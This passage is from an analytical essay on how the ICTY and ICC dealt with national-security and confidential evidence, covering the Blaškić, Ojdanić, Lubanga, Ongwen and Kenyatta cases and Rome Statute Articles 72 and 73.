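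Clark also testified in 2003 that the Bosnian Serb army was closely connected to the Yugoslav army, and that the Americans knew this "from electronic evidence, from reliable sources". If Milošević had asked what the electronic evidence was, Rule 70(D) would have let Clark refuse to answer. Clark added that the Americans had told General Perišić of the Serb military to turn off a link between the air defences of Bosnia and Serbia, which other people could check. Judges can reasonably give some weight to the claim about the air defences, but they should give very little to the general claim unless other evidence supports it.

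A judge deciding whether to admit such a witness could start by working out which questions the other side would need to ask to show that the testimony was wrong. If the terms allow those questions, a narrow summary or an official at the back of the court does little harm. If the terms forbid them, or allow them only after a warning to the witness's government, the judge should ask for better terms and exclude the testimony if the government refuses. The amici's 2003 suggestion avoids most of the problem with advance permission, because a government representative in the courtroom can object to a question once the lawyer has asked it, when the witness has had no time to prepare. The American representatives at Rubin's testimony worked in roughly this way.

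Excluding a witness is harder to justify when the defence has called them. In the Milutinović trial, the prosecution lost a witness and the exclusion protected the accused. In the Thaçi trial, exclusion would have deprived the accused of evidence because of conditions that a foreign government had set and the accused could not change. It is fairer then to hear the witness and discount whatever the prosecution could not test.

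## Ordering a state to hand over security documents

Rule 70 helps a court only when a government is willing to share its information. The ICTY's prosecutor wanted documents from Croatia, which had offered nothing, for the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, who had commanded the Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia during their conflict with the Bosnian Muslim army. On 15 January 1997 Judge Gabrielle Kirk McDonald issued subpoenas ordering Croatia and its defence minister, Gojko Šušak, to hand over the documents.

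Croatia said it was ready to cooperate, but argued that the tribunal had no authority to subpoena a sovereign state and should not have named a minister. ICTY's *Decision on the Objection of the Republic of Croatia* (1997) records that Croatia also claimed a right to tailor its assistance to protect its national security. Croatia did not attend the first hearing. After McDonald suspended the subpoenas, it handed over some documents and said that many of the others did not exist or that the request was too broad to answer. On 18 July three trial judges reinstated the subpoenas, and Croatia appealed.

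### The 1997 appeal judgment

On 29 October 1997 the appeals judges quashed the subpoenas but left the prosecutor with most of the power she wanted. They explained in ICTY's *Judgement on the Request of the Republic of Croatia for Review* (1997) that a subpoena carries a threat of punishment, and that the tribunal could not punish a state. The tribunal could still issue a binding order to Croatia, provided the order identified specific documents, set out why they were relevant, was not too burdensome and allowed enough time. The prosecutor could leave out titles and dates she had no means of knowing.

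The tribunal could not address such an order to the defence minister, because officials acting for a state are only its instruments. The judges also saw no practical use in summoning an official. An official whose government has told him to refuse cannot obey the court, and if he refuses on his own initiative, his government can compel him. But the judges held that if a government wants to comply and cannot make its official give up the documents, the tribunal may treat him as a private individual and prosecute him for contempt.

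If a state disobeys an order, the judges can make a formal finding of non-compliance, which the tribunal's president sends to the Security Council, but they may not recommend what the Council should do. The president had already reported failures to cooperate five times, and the Council had normally responded with a statement addressed to the state or authority concerned. The judges added that every UN member has a legal interest in compliance, so other governments could also press the state to obey.

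Croatia argued that each state must judge its own security needs. It relied on the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had merely noted Britain's refusal to produce naval documents. The appeals judges replied that the ICJ's statute does not oblige states to produce documents, whereas Article 29 of the ICTY's statute requires states to comply with the tribunal's orders and contains no exception for security. They added that military files may be the best evidence of who controlled the troops. If a state could withhold them simply by citing security, the tribunal might be unable to decide whether a commander was guilty.

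Croatia's stronger argument was that the statute did not need to mention national security because ordinary international law already protected it. This might well have succeeded against a court created by treaty, since the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. But the Charter makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, and the Security Council had created the ICTY under that chapter. The tribunal could therefore override Croatia's objection even though Croatia had never agreed to give it up. The judges even doubted the validity of Australian and New Zealand laws that let those governments refuse requests harmful to their security. The states that negotiated the ICC's treaty the following year kept more control for themselves in Article 72.

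### How one judge would screen the documents

The appeals judges accepted that some security concerns are legitimate. In paragraph 68 they suggested a procedure, which a trial chamber could adopt or change:

1. The judges consider whether the state is acting in good faith, including whether it has generally supported or opposed the tribunal's work.
2. The state submits the documents to a single judge, who reads them alone.
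3. If the documents are not in English or French, the state supplies certified translations, so that the tribunal's translators never see them.
4. The judge examines them in camera and ex parte, and nobody makes a transcript of the hearing.
5. The judge returns any document that is irrelevant, or whose relevance matters less than the state's security, and the tribunal keeps no copy. The state may black out parts of the others if a senior official briefly explains the redactions in a signed affidavit.
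6. In exceptional cases, a state acting in good faith may withhold one or two documents entirely because they are very sensitive and barely relevant. The responsible minister must sign an affidavit confirming that he has personally examined the document, summarising it, and explaining why it matters little to the trial and why the state wants to keep it.

A judge who doubts the minister's reasons can ask for a fuller affidavit or a private explanation. If the judge is still not satisfied, the trial chamber can find that the state has not complied.

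This is much stricter than Rule 70, under which a provider never has to justify its secrecy. But it carries a risk for the accused, because the judge must assess relevance without the defence's help. Suppose one document is a fuel log for a military police unit. The judge sees nothing of interest and returns it. The defence might have noticed that the unit drew its fuel from a different headquarters, which would suggest that it also took its orders from there. The minister's affidavit has the same weakness, since the minister must say how much a document matters to the trial but may not know what the defence will argue.

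The procedure also works only for documents the state admits to having. Croatia had already said that many of the requested papers did not exist, and a judge reading alone in The Hague cannot test that claim.

### Rule 54 bis

The tribunal later wrote much of this into Rule 54 bis of its rules of procedure. According to ICTY's *Decision on Request of the United States of America for Review* (2006), a party seeking an order must identify the documents as far as possible and show that they are relevant and necessary for a fair decision. It must also explain what reasonable steps it has taken to get the state's help voluntarily. A state can object only on national security grounds. It may ask the judges to hear its objection in closed session and accept redacted documents, and the judges can attach similar protections to the final order. If they issue an order without first hearing from the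 state, the state can apply to have it set aside on the same grounds.

The judges decide what counts as national security. In a 2005 dispute, Serbia and Montenegro used the rule to protect its defence council records, and the appeals judges held that a trial chamber does not have to accept a state's own description of its national security interest.

### Intercepts that came from another state

Dragoljub Ojdanić, one of Milutinović's co-accused, made the most ambitious request under Rule 54 bis. He had been chief of the Yugoslav general staff during NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, and he wanted NATO and its members to give him their recordings of his telephone calls. IWPR's *Briefly Noted* reports that his first application, in November 2002, covered every NATO state and six others, and the judges rejected it as too vague.

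Ojdanić's second request was narrower. It covered communications between 1 January and 20 June 1999 in which he spoke to any of 23 named people, or in which Yugoslav or Serbian officials mentioned him. The communications also had to bear on one of four issues, such as whether he knew about the deportation of Kosovo Albanians. Ojdanić argued that recordings made by his opponents in the war would settle what he had said. Without them, he had only his own and his colleagues' memories of conversations six or seven years old, which he said the prosecution would attack as unreliable.

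In November 2005 the trial chamber ordered the United States, Canada, Iceland, Luxembourg and NATO to produce the material. The United States appealed, arguing that even a yes or no answer would reveal what it could intercept. It had searched its files and told Ojdanić that it had found no exculpatory material on the four issues. On 12 May 2006 the appeals judges held that the request was specific enough, and that a state cannot limit a request to what it considers helpful to the accused, because only the defence can judge that.

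Ojdanić still lost, for two reasons. The United States had offered him some information under Rule 70, and he had refused it because the Americans could then stop him from using it at trial. The judges held that he had to accept such an offer before asking for an order. They also held that the trial chamber was wrong to treat the information's origin as irrelevant, because protective measures in court would not stop allies from losing trust in the United States if it handed over their intelligence. A properly drafted order would therefore leave out anything the United States did not own.

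Three days later the judges applied the same principle to NATO. According to IWPR's *Appeals Chamber Rules on Ojdanic Documents*, NATO had argued that it gathered no intelligence itself and that its members controlled whatever it held. Cogan (2007), in *Cooperation with international tribunals*, notes that NATO also denied having any of the requested material. The judges could have decided the appeal on that denial alone, but they ignored it.

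These decisions brought originator control into the tribunal's law, but they leave a gap. If one state records a call and gives an ally a copy, the accused can seek an order against the first state but not against the ally, even if the first state has lost its recording or refuses to obey. He may not even know which state made the recording, and the 2006 decisions do not require the ally to tell him. The judges relied partly on Ojdanić's ability to pursue the other NATO members directly, and they limited their ruling to "these circumstances". An accused could therefore argue that a state holding a copy should produce it, or at least show it to a judge, when he cannot get the recording elsewhere.

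The judges provided a partial remedy in a footnote. If a state supplies information under Rule 70 but will not let a party use it in court, the party can ask the judges to examine it in camera and ex parte. The judges cannot order disclosure, but they can take other measures in the interests of justice, presumably including counterbalancing measures. Cogan points out, however, that the ICTY's judges had no security clearances, so the United States could not have passed them the intercepts anyway.

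Cogan also suspected Ojdanić of "graymail", which means demanding secrets in the hope that a government will abandon a prosecution rather than reveal them. One of Ojdanić's lawyers, Peter Robinson, had published a novel in which the lawyer for a Serbian warlord named Dragoljub plans to do this. Cogan may have been right, but the recordings could still have been important, because a commander accused of knowing about deportations has an obvious use for a record of what people told him. Ojdanić did later negotiate, and on 7 June 2006 he asked the ICTY to apply Rule 70 to information that the United States was going to give him.

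### What Croatia produced

On 30 January 1998 the judges in the Blaškić trial issued Croatia a binding order that followed the appeal judgment. Croatia challenged this too. IWPR's *Binding-Order Hearing* (1998) reports that at a hearing that April, Croatia objected that the request was too general, disputed the documents' relevance and called binding orders "merely cosmetically changed subpoenas".

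ICTY's *Order to the Republic of Croatia for the Production of Documents* (1998) records that Croatia had not produced a single relevant document by 13 February. Croatia had promised documents or precise answers by late May, but on 24 June it delivered papers on only three items on the list. In July, going by the prosecutor's description of the response, the trial judges considered it "totally insufficient". They ordered Croatia to produce a shorter list of documents by noon on 29 July, the day the prosecution was due to finish presenting its evidence. IWPR's *Blaskic Trial* (1998) reports that the prosecution had meanwhile submitted more than 100 documents obtained from Bosnia and Herzegovina, including several orders signed by Blaškić.

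Eighteen months after the first subpoena, the judges were still setting deadlines. The July order contains no finding of non-compliance and mentions no document going to a single judge for screening. A report to the Security Council might have embarrassed Croatia, but the judges would still have had to try Blaškić without the documents.

On 3 March 2000 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Tihomir Blaškić on 19 counts and sentenced him to 45 years in prison. The archives opened only after Croatia's president, Franjo Tuđman, died in December 1999. The journalist Marlise Simons reported that intelligence files turned up at a military base near Split and that the new government ordered them opened in 2000. Sullivan (2003), in *Court Round-up*, instead says they were found in the basement of the intelligence service.

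Blaškić asked the appeals judges to consider more than 8,000 pages of new material, and they admitted 108 items. In July 2004 they overturned all but three of his convictions and cut his sentence to nine years. They acquitted him over the massacre at Ahmići, where attackers had killed more than 100 civilians. SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, reported that the judges found he had not ordered the killings, had no effective control over the units responsible and had ordered an investigation afterwards. He had been in custody since 1996 and left prison within days of the ruling.

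The new documents were only part of the reason for this result. ICTY's *Appeals Chamber Judgement in the case the Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaskic* (2004) explains that the trial judges had also set too low a standard for guilt. They had convicted a commander for giving orders while knowing of any risk of crimes, when the law required awareness of a substantial likelihood. Where such an error affected a finding, the appeals judges first applied the correct law to the original evidence, and considered the new material only if that evidence still convinced them of his guilt. Some convictions might therefore have been overturned even without Croatia's help. The appeals judges nevertheless blamed Croatia's lack of cooperation for keeping the material out of the trial.

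The day after the judgment, Stjepan Mesić, Tuđman's successor, told the Croatian news agency Hina that people had withheld documents relevant to Blaškić's defence to hide a parallel chain of command and protect those who belonged to it. If he was right, the screening procedure could hardly have worked, because it relied on Croatia to list its documents honestly and would have let a Croatian minister vouch that the most sensitive ones had little relevance.

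Some doubt remained after the change of government. Blaškić's lawyer, Anto Nobilo, told the journalist Dominic Hipkins that he hoped Croatia had released everything relevant but could not be sure. The defence ministry stored papers in its own vaults, separate from the state archives, and its spokesman said it was obliged to keep them top secret.

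## The Lubanga case and evidence the prosecutor could not disclose

Croatia withheld documents from Tihomir Blaškić's trial by keeping them in its own archives. In Thomas Lubanga's case at the ICC, the prosecutor already had the documents the defence wanted, but he had promised the organisations that supplied them not to pass them on.

Lubanga founded and led the Union of Congolese Patriots (UPC), a militia in Ituri, in the north-eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, charged him with recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight in 2002 and 2003. His trial was going to be the court's first, but the judges stopped it on 13 June 2008, ten days before it was due to open.

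### Two duties that conflict

Article 54(3)(e) of the court's statute allows the prosecutor to accept documents in confidence and "solely for the purpose of generating new evidence". He may agree not to disclose them at any stage of the case unless the provider consents. The drafters took the idea from the ICTY's Rule 70. Rule 82 of the ICC's rules carries over Rule 70's protections for a provider that later lets the prosecutor use its material as evidence.

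Under Article 67(2), the prosecutor must also give the defence any exculpatory material he has, as soon as practicable. The article makes no exception for confidential documents, and if there is doubt about what he must disclose, "the Court shall decide".

Suppose the UN gives the prosecutor, in confidence, a peacekeeper's memo recording that a local commander ignored Lubanga's orders. The prosecutor must break either his promise to the UN or his duty to disclose the memo to the accused. Whiting (2009), in *Lead Evidence and Discovery before the International Criminal Court*, pointed out that the statutes and rules gave no clear guidance on how to resolve this conflict, or on what should happen if it could not be resolved.

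### How confidentiality became the default

Most of the disputed documents came from the UN, which had a peacekeeping mission in Congo called MONUC. The ICC's 2004 agreement with the UN allowed the prosecutor to accept UN documents on condition that he showed them to nobody else, including the court's own judges. A later memorandum with MONUC applied that condition to every document from the mission unless a senior peacekeeping official specified otherwise in writing.

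The International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor against the decision* (2008) records how much material the prosecutor obtained under confidentiality agreements. The defence said that these agreements covered about 55% of the material from the Congo investigation and some 8,000 documents in Lubanga's case, and that the prosecutor did not contest these figures. In a second Congo case, which concerned a single day's attack on one village, the prosecution had collected 1,632 documents under Article 54(3)(e).

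At a hearing in May 2008, a prosecution lawyer told the judges that neither the prosecutor nor the UN had ever intended all this material to be used only for leads. The aim was to get the documents quickly, pick out those useful as evidence, and then ask for permission to use them. The prosecution had relied on an understanding, set out in a 2005 letter to the UN, that the UN would generally try to agree.

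Asking providers to lift their restrictions worked better for the evidence the prosecution wanted to use. By January 2008 they had done so for some incriminating documents. Two months later they were still refusing to release 181 documents that might help the defence, and had not yet answered about another 35.

### The stay of 13 June 2008

In April the judges ordered the prosecutor to give them the documents. When he said he could not, they asked for descriptions, but he said the agreements ruled that out too. In May the judges promised in court not to pass anything on without the providers' consent, but the UN still refused. Other providers let the judges see 32 documents, redacted and without revealing who had sent them.

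By 10 June there were 207 undisclosed items, 156 of them from the UN. The UN had just agreed to release two documents to the defence. It was willing to discuss giving the judges "elements of information" from 33 more, but there was no progress on the other 121.

In the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008), the trial judges called the prosecutor's use of Article 54(3)(e) "a wholesale and serious abuse". They accepted that the UN had acted in good faith and did not need to find that the prosecutor had acted in bad faith. They stayed the proceedings because Lubanga could not see evidence that might help him, and the judges could not check whether a trial without it would be fair. On 2 July they ordered his release, but he remained in custody while the prosecutor appealed.

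The prosecutor thought the judges should have relied on his assessment. He had been open about the existence of the documents, had given the defence other evidence on similar points, and had explained why none of the withheld material would change the verdict. But his office had first identified some of the documents as ones that could affect the verdict, and then maintained that they would not in fact do so. The judges could not test that claim. They also doubted that similar evidence could ever replace a particular exculpatory document, since the accused has a right to both.

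### What the appeals judges decided

On 21 October 2008 the appeals judges unanimously upheld the stay. They held that the prosecutor may use Article 54(3)(e) only to obtain material that will lead to new evidence, not as a general way of collecting evidence. He can still ask later to use a document in court, and there is no limit on how many documents he may accept. The ICTY had looked at how the prosecutor used the information, and the ICC also looks at why he obtained it.

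The appeals judges then held that the trial judges must see any confidential material that may be exculpatory. The victims' lawyers had argued that Article 67(2) covers only "evidence", and that a confidential document cannot become evidence until the provider consents. The appeals judges rejected this argument because it would let a prosecutor withhold large amounts of material without any check by the court. They relied on a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights that the prosecution cannot itself decide whether the public interest in secrecy outweighs the importance of hidden information to the defence.

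The judges can examine the material but cannot release it, because they must respect the confidentiality agreement. They review it ex parte and decide whether the prosecutor would have had to disclose it if it had not been confidential. If so, the prosecutor reports the ruling to the provider and asks again for consent, which the provider may still refuse.

After a refusal, the judges look for a counterbalancing measure. The prosecutor had suggested giving the defence a summary or similar evidence from another source, admitting the relevant fact, or amending or dropping a charge. The appeals judges thought such measures might be enough, especially if few documents were involved. They were more open than the trial judges to using similar evidence, provided that judges could compare it with the original.

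If no measure can make the trial fair, the judges can stay the case. The appeals judges had described a stay as permanent in a 2006 ruling on Lubanga's claim that the prosecutor had colluded in his illegal detention and ill-treatment in Congo. They now accepted that a stay could be conditional when the obstacle to a fair trial might disappear. The trial judges would have to review the stay from time to time, and might have to make it permanent if the delay became unfair.

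This lets the provider decide whether the defence sees a document, and the judges decide whether the trial goes ahead. It works well when the provider wants a conviction, because refusing consent could end the case. But a government that wanted to protect an accused person could give the prosecutor an important exculpatory file in confidence, then refuse to release it so that the case collapses. The prosecutor's best protection is to find out roughly what a file contains before agreeing to the terms, as the appeals judges told him to do.

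Another difficulty is that the ICC judges who read the secret documents also decide whether the accused is guilty, so they might read something incriminating that the accused could never answer. The trial judges saw their dual role as an advantage, since they would know how much a document might affect their verdict. Lubanga's lawyers accepted the risk at a hearing in May, although they later insisted that only the defence could properly judge what would help it. Judge Georghios Pikis took a similar view in a separate opinion, and doubted whether the trial judges had any legal basis for promising the UN secrecy.

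### How the providers came to agree

After the stay, the UN offered to let the judges read its documents at the Peace Palace in The Hague, without taking notes. On 24 June the judges replied that they were unlikely to accept a system that depended on their memory. They also wanted to refer to the documents when explaining their decisions in writing, and they would not read anything that the appeals judges could not see.

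By late August the UN had agreed to release 53 documents to the defence in full and 83 with redactions, while 16 remained under review. It would now let the trial judges take notes on the material it was withholding. But the judges would have to return that material after reading it and black out any quotations in their notes until the appeals judges accepted the same confidentiality terms.

Six non-governmental organisations had supplied the remaining documents, about fifty. They let the judges read these without redactions, but the prosecution could identify only three that were likely to be disclosed to the defence. None of the six organisations would let the defence know its name.

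In the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the Prosecution's Application to Lift the Stay of Proceedings* (3 September 2008), the trial judges refused to restart the case. They needed to keep the documents throughout the trial, because a page that looked unimportant at the start might matter after a witness had testified. They also noted that the appeals judges might have to review a decision with the important passages blacked out. They told the prosecutor they would be satisfied if both they and the appeals judges could see everything without redactions, and if they could keep the documents themselves. They would then go through the documents and decide what the defence needed.

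The prosecutor soon obtained that access. According to Human Rights Watch, he told the trial judges on 13 October that he could give them and the appeals judges all of the documents, and he had until 22 October to deliver them. On 14 October he tried to drop the parts of his appeal about his use of Article 54(3)(e), arguing that the question no longer mattered. The appeals judges ruled on it anyway because it was closely connected to whether the stay was justified.

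The public decisions do not explain why the providers changed their minds, but the stay was probably the main reason. Before the stay, the UN had released only two of the disputed documents to the defence. Within ten weeks of the stay, it had agreed to release 53 in full. By then the judges had also ordered Lubanga's release. The judges' detailed conditions also helped, because they showed the providers how to save the trial by trusting a few judges, without first agreeing to give everything to the defence.

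On 18 November the trial judges lifted the stay because the reasons for it had "fallen away", according to the International Criminal Court's *Stay of proceedings in the Lubanga case is lifted*. They had reviewed each document and the prosecution's proposals for disclosing it. Opinio Juris' *Stay Lifted in the Lubanga Trial* first cited someone at the hearing, who said the defence would get everything, seemingly without restriction. It then added a more sceptical comment, pointing out that the prosecution still expected, in its latest filings, to withhold some material.

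In January 2009 the judges gave their written reasons for lifting the stay of proceedings. A case note on them, *Reasons for oral decision lifting the stay of proceedings* (2012), lists two main issues: whether the judges could allow the prosecution to withhold information to protect people put at risk by the court's work, and how to keep the trial fair if they did.

### What the documents contained

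The prosecution had described the documents by category in March 2008. Some suggested that children had joined the UPC voluntarily or that their parents had sent them. Others concerned the use of child soldiers by rival groups, the UPC's political aims, or kind acts by Lubanga. The prosecution thought none of this could affect the verdict. That was reasonable for the evidence about volunteers, because enlisting a child under 15 is a crime even if the child is willing, though such evidence might still affect the sentence.

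The prosecution accepted that, in principle, other categories of evidence could affect the verdict. These included evidence that Lubanga had a mental condition, had been intoxicated, or had acted under duress or in self-defence. Some documents indicated that he had tried to demobilise child soldiers, that he had too little control over the people who committed the crimes, or that Uganda and Rwanda controlled the UPC. The appeals judges singled out the evidence about his control over his troops, which they said could fundamentally affect the verdict.

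The prosecution kept a document confidential under one of the agreements before giving it to Lubanga's lawyers. Shortly afterwards, the lawyers told the judges that it was in fact public.

The trial opened in January 2009. The judges convicted Lubanga in March 2012 and later sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The documents evidently did not clear him, but the stay was not necessarily a mistake. In June 2008 the judges had seen only redacted versions of 32 of the more than 200 documents, and they could not have known how much the rest mattered.

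### Was confidentiality the price of access?

The prosecutor argued that without the agreements he would never have received the documents and could not have investigated in Congo. The war was still going on, and the UN and aid groups needed to protect their staff there. He had not yet chosen his cases when he began collecting documents, so he could not ask for papers on particular subjects or tell which ones might later help a defendant.

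There is good evidence that some providers were in danger. Human Rights Watch pointed out that sources working in countries where the court investigates could be at risk if others learned of their cooperation. In September, the six organisations were still withholding their names from the defence, even though this was helping to keep the trial from restarting. The appeals judges accepted that confidential information can be important early in an investigation, and that a prosecutor cannot always predict how he will use it.

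The argument is much weaker for the UN documents. The prosecutor told the appeals judges that in most cases he had agreed to confidentiality only after it became clear that the provider would not otherwise share the material. He excluded documents from the UN mission in Congo from this claim, but the UN had supplied about three-quarters of the undisclosed items. He also attributed the memorandum with the mission to the court's registrar, who had signed it under the president's authority. The judges noted that the prosecutor had signed it too and should have told them so.

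The UN's later decisions also suggest that many of its documents did not need such strict protection. It agreed to release roughly a third of them to the defence without conditions. Some may have become less sensitive since 2004, but that cannot explain why the UN refused in early June 2008 but agreed by August. The defence complained that none of the providers had given specific reasons for secrecy. It also complained that the prosecutor had accepted the restrictions to get the documents faster, and the prosecutor's own lawyer had said much the same.

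The risk to people in Congo also does not explain why the prosecutor agreed to keep the documents from the judges. A militia could punish an informant if it learned their name, but it was much less likely to learn it from three judges in The Hague who had promised to keep the documents secret than from the defence or the press. The UN might have worried about leaks or setting a precedent, but the prosecutor could at least have asked for an exception for the judges, as the 2004 agreement left him free to do.

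His best point is that the defence would not have been better off if the UN had kept its files to itself. Lubanga still would not have seen the documents, and some crimes might have gone uninvestigated. But a prosecutor who holds the whole collection can ask the provider to release the pages that support the prosecution while those that help the defence stay secret. That is less fair than a trial in which neither side has the files, so the judges needed to see them.

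### Later practice at the ICC

After the 2008 judgment, a prosecutor who is offered a confidential file has to consider what it is likely to contain, whether the defence might need it and whether the judges will be able to see it. These questions make a blanket agreement like the one with MONUC hard to defend. They also slow cooperation, because the prosecutor may have to negotiate separate terms for different sets of documents. Whiting expected the conflict between confidential leads and disclosure to remain prominent at the court.

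In July 2010 the trial judges stayed Lubanga's case again, because the prosecutor would not obey their orders to identify to the defence an intermediary who had helped his investigators in the field. The International Criminal Court's appeals judges reversed that stay. They held that the prosecutor had to obey the orders, but that the trial judges should have tried sanctions against him before staying the case. Sanctions would have done little in 2008, because the prosecutor could not release the documents without the providers' consent. A stay therefore makes more sense when a provider refuses consent than when the prosecutor defies the court.

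In July 2023 President Joe Biden ordered American agencies, which have far greater intelligence resources than the UN mission in Congo, to share evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine with the ICC. The Defense Department had resisted for months because it feared setting a precedent for prosecutions of Americans. Because the United States is not a member of the court, it could decide what to share and on what terms. In February 2025 President Donald Trump authorised sanctions against the court's officials and people who assist them, and imposed them on the prosecutor, Karim Khan. It is not publicly known what the agencies gave the court under Biden's order, or whether they shared anything more in 2025 or 2026.

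## What the ICC can do when a state refuses on national security grounds

In Lubanga's case, the ICC prosecutor already had the secret documents, and the dispute was over who else could read them. A state that has not given its documents to the court is in a stronger position. If it says releasing them would harm its national security, the judges can question the refusal, report it and draw conclusions from it, but they cannot order the state to hand the documents over.

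### The steps in Article 72

*Rome Statute Art. 72* applies whenever disclosure would harm a state's national security "in the opinion of that State", so the state does not have to convince anyone first. It also applies when a witness, such as a retired general, refuses to answer on security grounds and the state confirms the objection. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. If a state learns that someone else is about to disclose its information, it has a right to intervene in the case and object.
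2. The state must take all reasonable steps to settle the matter with the prosecutor, the defence or the judges. They can narrow the request, look for the same evidence elsewhere, or agree on a summary, redactions or a hearing in camera or ex parte.
3. If the state thinks no arrangement would protect its security, it must tell the court and give specific reasons, unless the reasons would themselves give away the secret.
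4. The judges decide whether the evidence is relevant and necessary to establish guilt or innocence.
5. If it is, paragraph 7 of the article gives them different powers depending on how the dispute arose.

Most disputes would begin with the court asking a member state for documents or evidence. Article 93(4) of the *Rome Statute* lets the state refuse if they relate to its national security. The judges cannot then order disclosure, but they can hold further consultations, in secret if necessary, and can draw an inference about whether a fact existed. If they conclude that the state is misusing the exception, they can refer the state under Article 87(7) to the Assembly of States Parties, which consists of all the court's members, or to the Security Council if the Council sent the matter to the court.

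"In all other circumstances", the judges can order disclosure. Suppose an army keeps a log of its radio messages. If the prosecutor asks the defence ministry for the log and the ministry relies on Article 93(4) to refuse, the ministry keeps the log. But if the accused is a former officer who took a copy home and wants to use it at trial, the state can only object, and the judges can overrule it. The log is equally secret in both cases, but in the second the state no longer has the only copy.

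Article 72 mentions closed hearings but does not require the state to produce the document at one. By contrast, the ICTY's appeals judges in the Blaškić case had expected a state to show its papers to a single judge. ICC judges may have to decide whether a document is necessary without seeing it, and whether a refusal is honest without hearing the reasons. They would have to rely on the circumstances, such as whether the state has released similar papers before or whether the accused belongs to its government.

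Some states have also protected themselves through their own laws. Section 39 of Britain's International Criminal Court Act 2001, reproduced in *Refusal of ICC request*, makes a minister's certificate "conclusive evidence" that disclosure would harm British security. The certificate binds British courts, but the ICC could still find that Britain had broken its obligations. Article 72 supports such laws much more than the ICTY's statute did.

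### Secrets that belong to another state

Article 73 of the Rome Statute (United Nations, 2002) applies originator control to information that a state received in confidence. If the court asks Germany for an intercepted call that France supplied in confidence, Germany must ask France for consent. Because France is a member of the court, it must either consent or undertake to resolve the matter with the judges under Article 72.

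If the United States supplied the recording and refuses consent, Germany only has to tell the court that it cannot hand the recording over because of an earlier promise of confidentiality. The United States does not have to explain its refusal, because it is not a member of the court. The same rule applies if the recording has nothing to do with national security, as long as the United States supplied it in confidence.

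Article 73 is a general rule, whereas the ICTY's judges limited their similar ruling on Ojdanić's intercepts to the circumstances of his case. Article 73 gives the ICC's judges no remedy when a non-member refuses to let a member disclose information it received from the non-member in confidence. This could be a serious gap, since a member's most useful file on a war may well have come from American intelligence, and the United States is not a member.

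### Why the negotiators chose a weaker rule

The negotiators in Rome in June and July 1998 could have copied the ICTY's rule from the Blaškić case, which let judges decide whether a state's security claim was justified. Croatia, which had argued against that rule in Blaškić and lost, proposed it for the ICC on 29 June. The United Nations' *Proposal Submitted by Croatia* (1998) would have stopped states from withholding evidence on security grounds until judges had found their concerns legitimate. Croatia saw "no reason to apply different practices" to the ICC, and presumably did not want to be one of the few states under the stricter rule.

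Human Rights Watch also wanted the court to be the "ultimate arbiter" of security claims. It warned that states might otherwise withhold information to avoid incriminating their political leaders.

The conference instead gave states the final decision. Beaucillon (2012) describes Article 72 as a cautious compromise, reached after hard bargaining, that put the state rather than a powerful court at the centre. According to the commentary chapter *Art.72 Protection of national security information*, states worried about having to give the court material on request, about the prosecutor passing on what they had supplied in confidence, and about third parties revealing their secrets.

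The ICC's founders needed states to join by choice, unlike the Security Council when it created the ICTY, and the court might one day investigate those states' own soldiers. A government that keeps intelligence files from its own courts would be very unlikely to ratify a treaty that let foreign judges order their release. The compromise did not win over the United States, which voted against the statute, but it may have helped persuade Britain and France to join.

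The ICC's powers are closer in practice to the ICTY's than they look, since the ICTY could only report a disobedient state to the Security Council. The important difference is that a state that refused an ICTY order was in breach, while a state that relies on Article 72 in good faith is acting lawfully, so the ICC has no breach to report.

### Uganda's objection in the Ongwen trial

Uganda formally invoked Article 72 in the trial of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Ugandan rebel group the Lord's Resistance Army. Ongwen argued that he had acted under duress, because the group's leader, Joseph Kony, would otherwise have killed him. His lawyers wanted to know more about the 2007 death of Kony's deputy, Vincent Otti, because Kony's threats against other commanders would be easier to believe if he had killed his own deputy.

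The prosecution asked Uganda for details of Otti's death on 23 November 2007 and received information in reply, according to International Justice Monitor's *Ongwen Lawyers Pursue Details of Vincent Otti’s Death as Part of* (2018). In January 2018 the defence asked the judges to order the prosecution to disclose all its requests to Uganda and Uganda's answers. Judge Bertram Schmitt ruled that the defence could learn the identity of an informant the prosecution had used.

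Uganda's attorney general wrote to the court on 24 April, and the prosecution and the defence both responded on 7 May, according to the ICC's list of filings. On 1 June Schmitt reversed the ruling because of Uganda's security objection. The journalist Susan Kendi reports that he then refused to let the defence appeal.

Uganda therefore got what it wanted in less than six weeks. Since the prosecution already knew who the informant was, it seems the judge could have ordered disclosure but chose not to. But protecting an informant is one of the easiest security claims to accept, and Ongwen's lawyers could still argue that Kony had killed Otti even if they didn't know who had told the authorities about the killing. Judges might be less willing to agree if a state wanted to hide its own army's crimes.

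### Kenya and the effect of a referral

In April 2012, the ICC prosecution asked Kenya for financial and other records about Uhuru Kenyatta, whom it had charged with crimes against humanity over the violence that followed the country's 2007 election. Kenyatta became president in 2013 while awaiting trial. The request led to the court's longest dispute over documents from a state, though the dispute was not about national security.

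The ICC's *Decision on Prosecution's application for a finding of non-compliance under Article 87(7)* (2014) describes a revised request for eight types of record, covering companies, land, tax, vehicles, bank accounts, foreign exchange, telephones and intelligence. Kenya fully satisfied only the intelligence request. It said that its intelligence service had not been targeting Kenyatta and therefore had no records, and the prosecution accepted this answer.

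For the other records, Kenya mostly pleaded practical difficulties. Its land ministry said it could not trace Kenyatta's land transfers unless the prosecution supplied a personal tax number and the title certificate for each piece of land. The judges looked up the ministry's public search form, which suggested that the tax number required was that of the person making the search. Kenya provided three or four months of bank statements, with Kenyatta's consent, although the request covered more than three years. It did not identify a single telephone number he had used as a cabinet minister, and the prosecution said the government's supposed inability to find one was "not to be taken seriously".

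On 3 December 2014 the trial judges found that Kenya had not cooperated in good faith and that this had affected their ability to establish the truth. They still refused to refer Kenya to the Assembly, because they thought the prosecution had been slow to pursue the records and too ready to accept Kenya's explanations. The prosecution had also admitted that its evidence was too weak for a trial and that it could only speculate about what the missing records contained. It withdrew the charges on 5 December.

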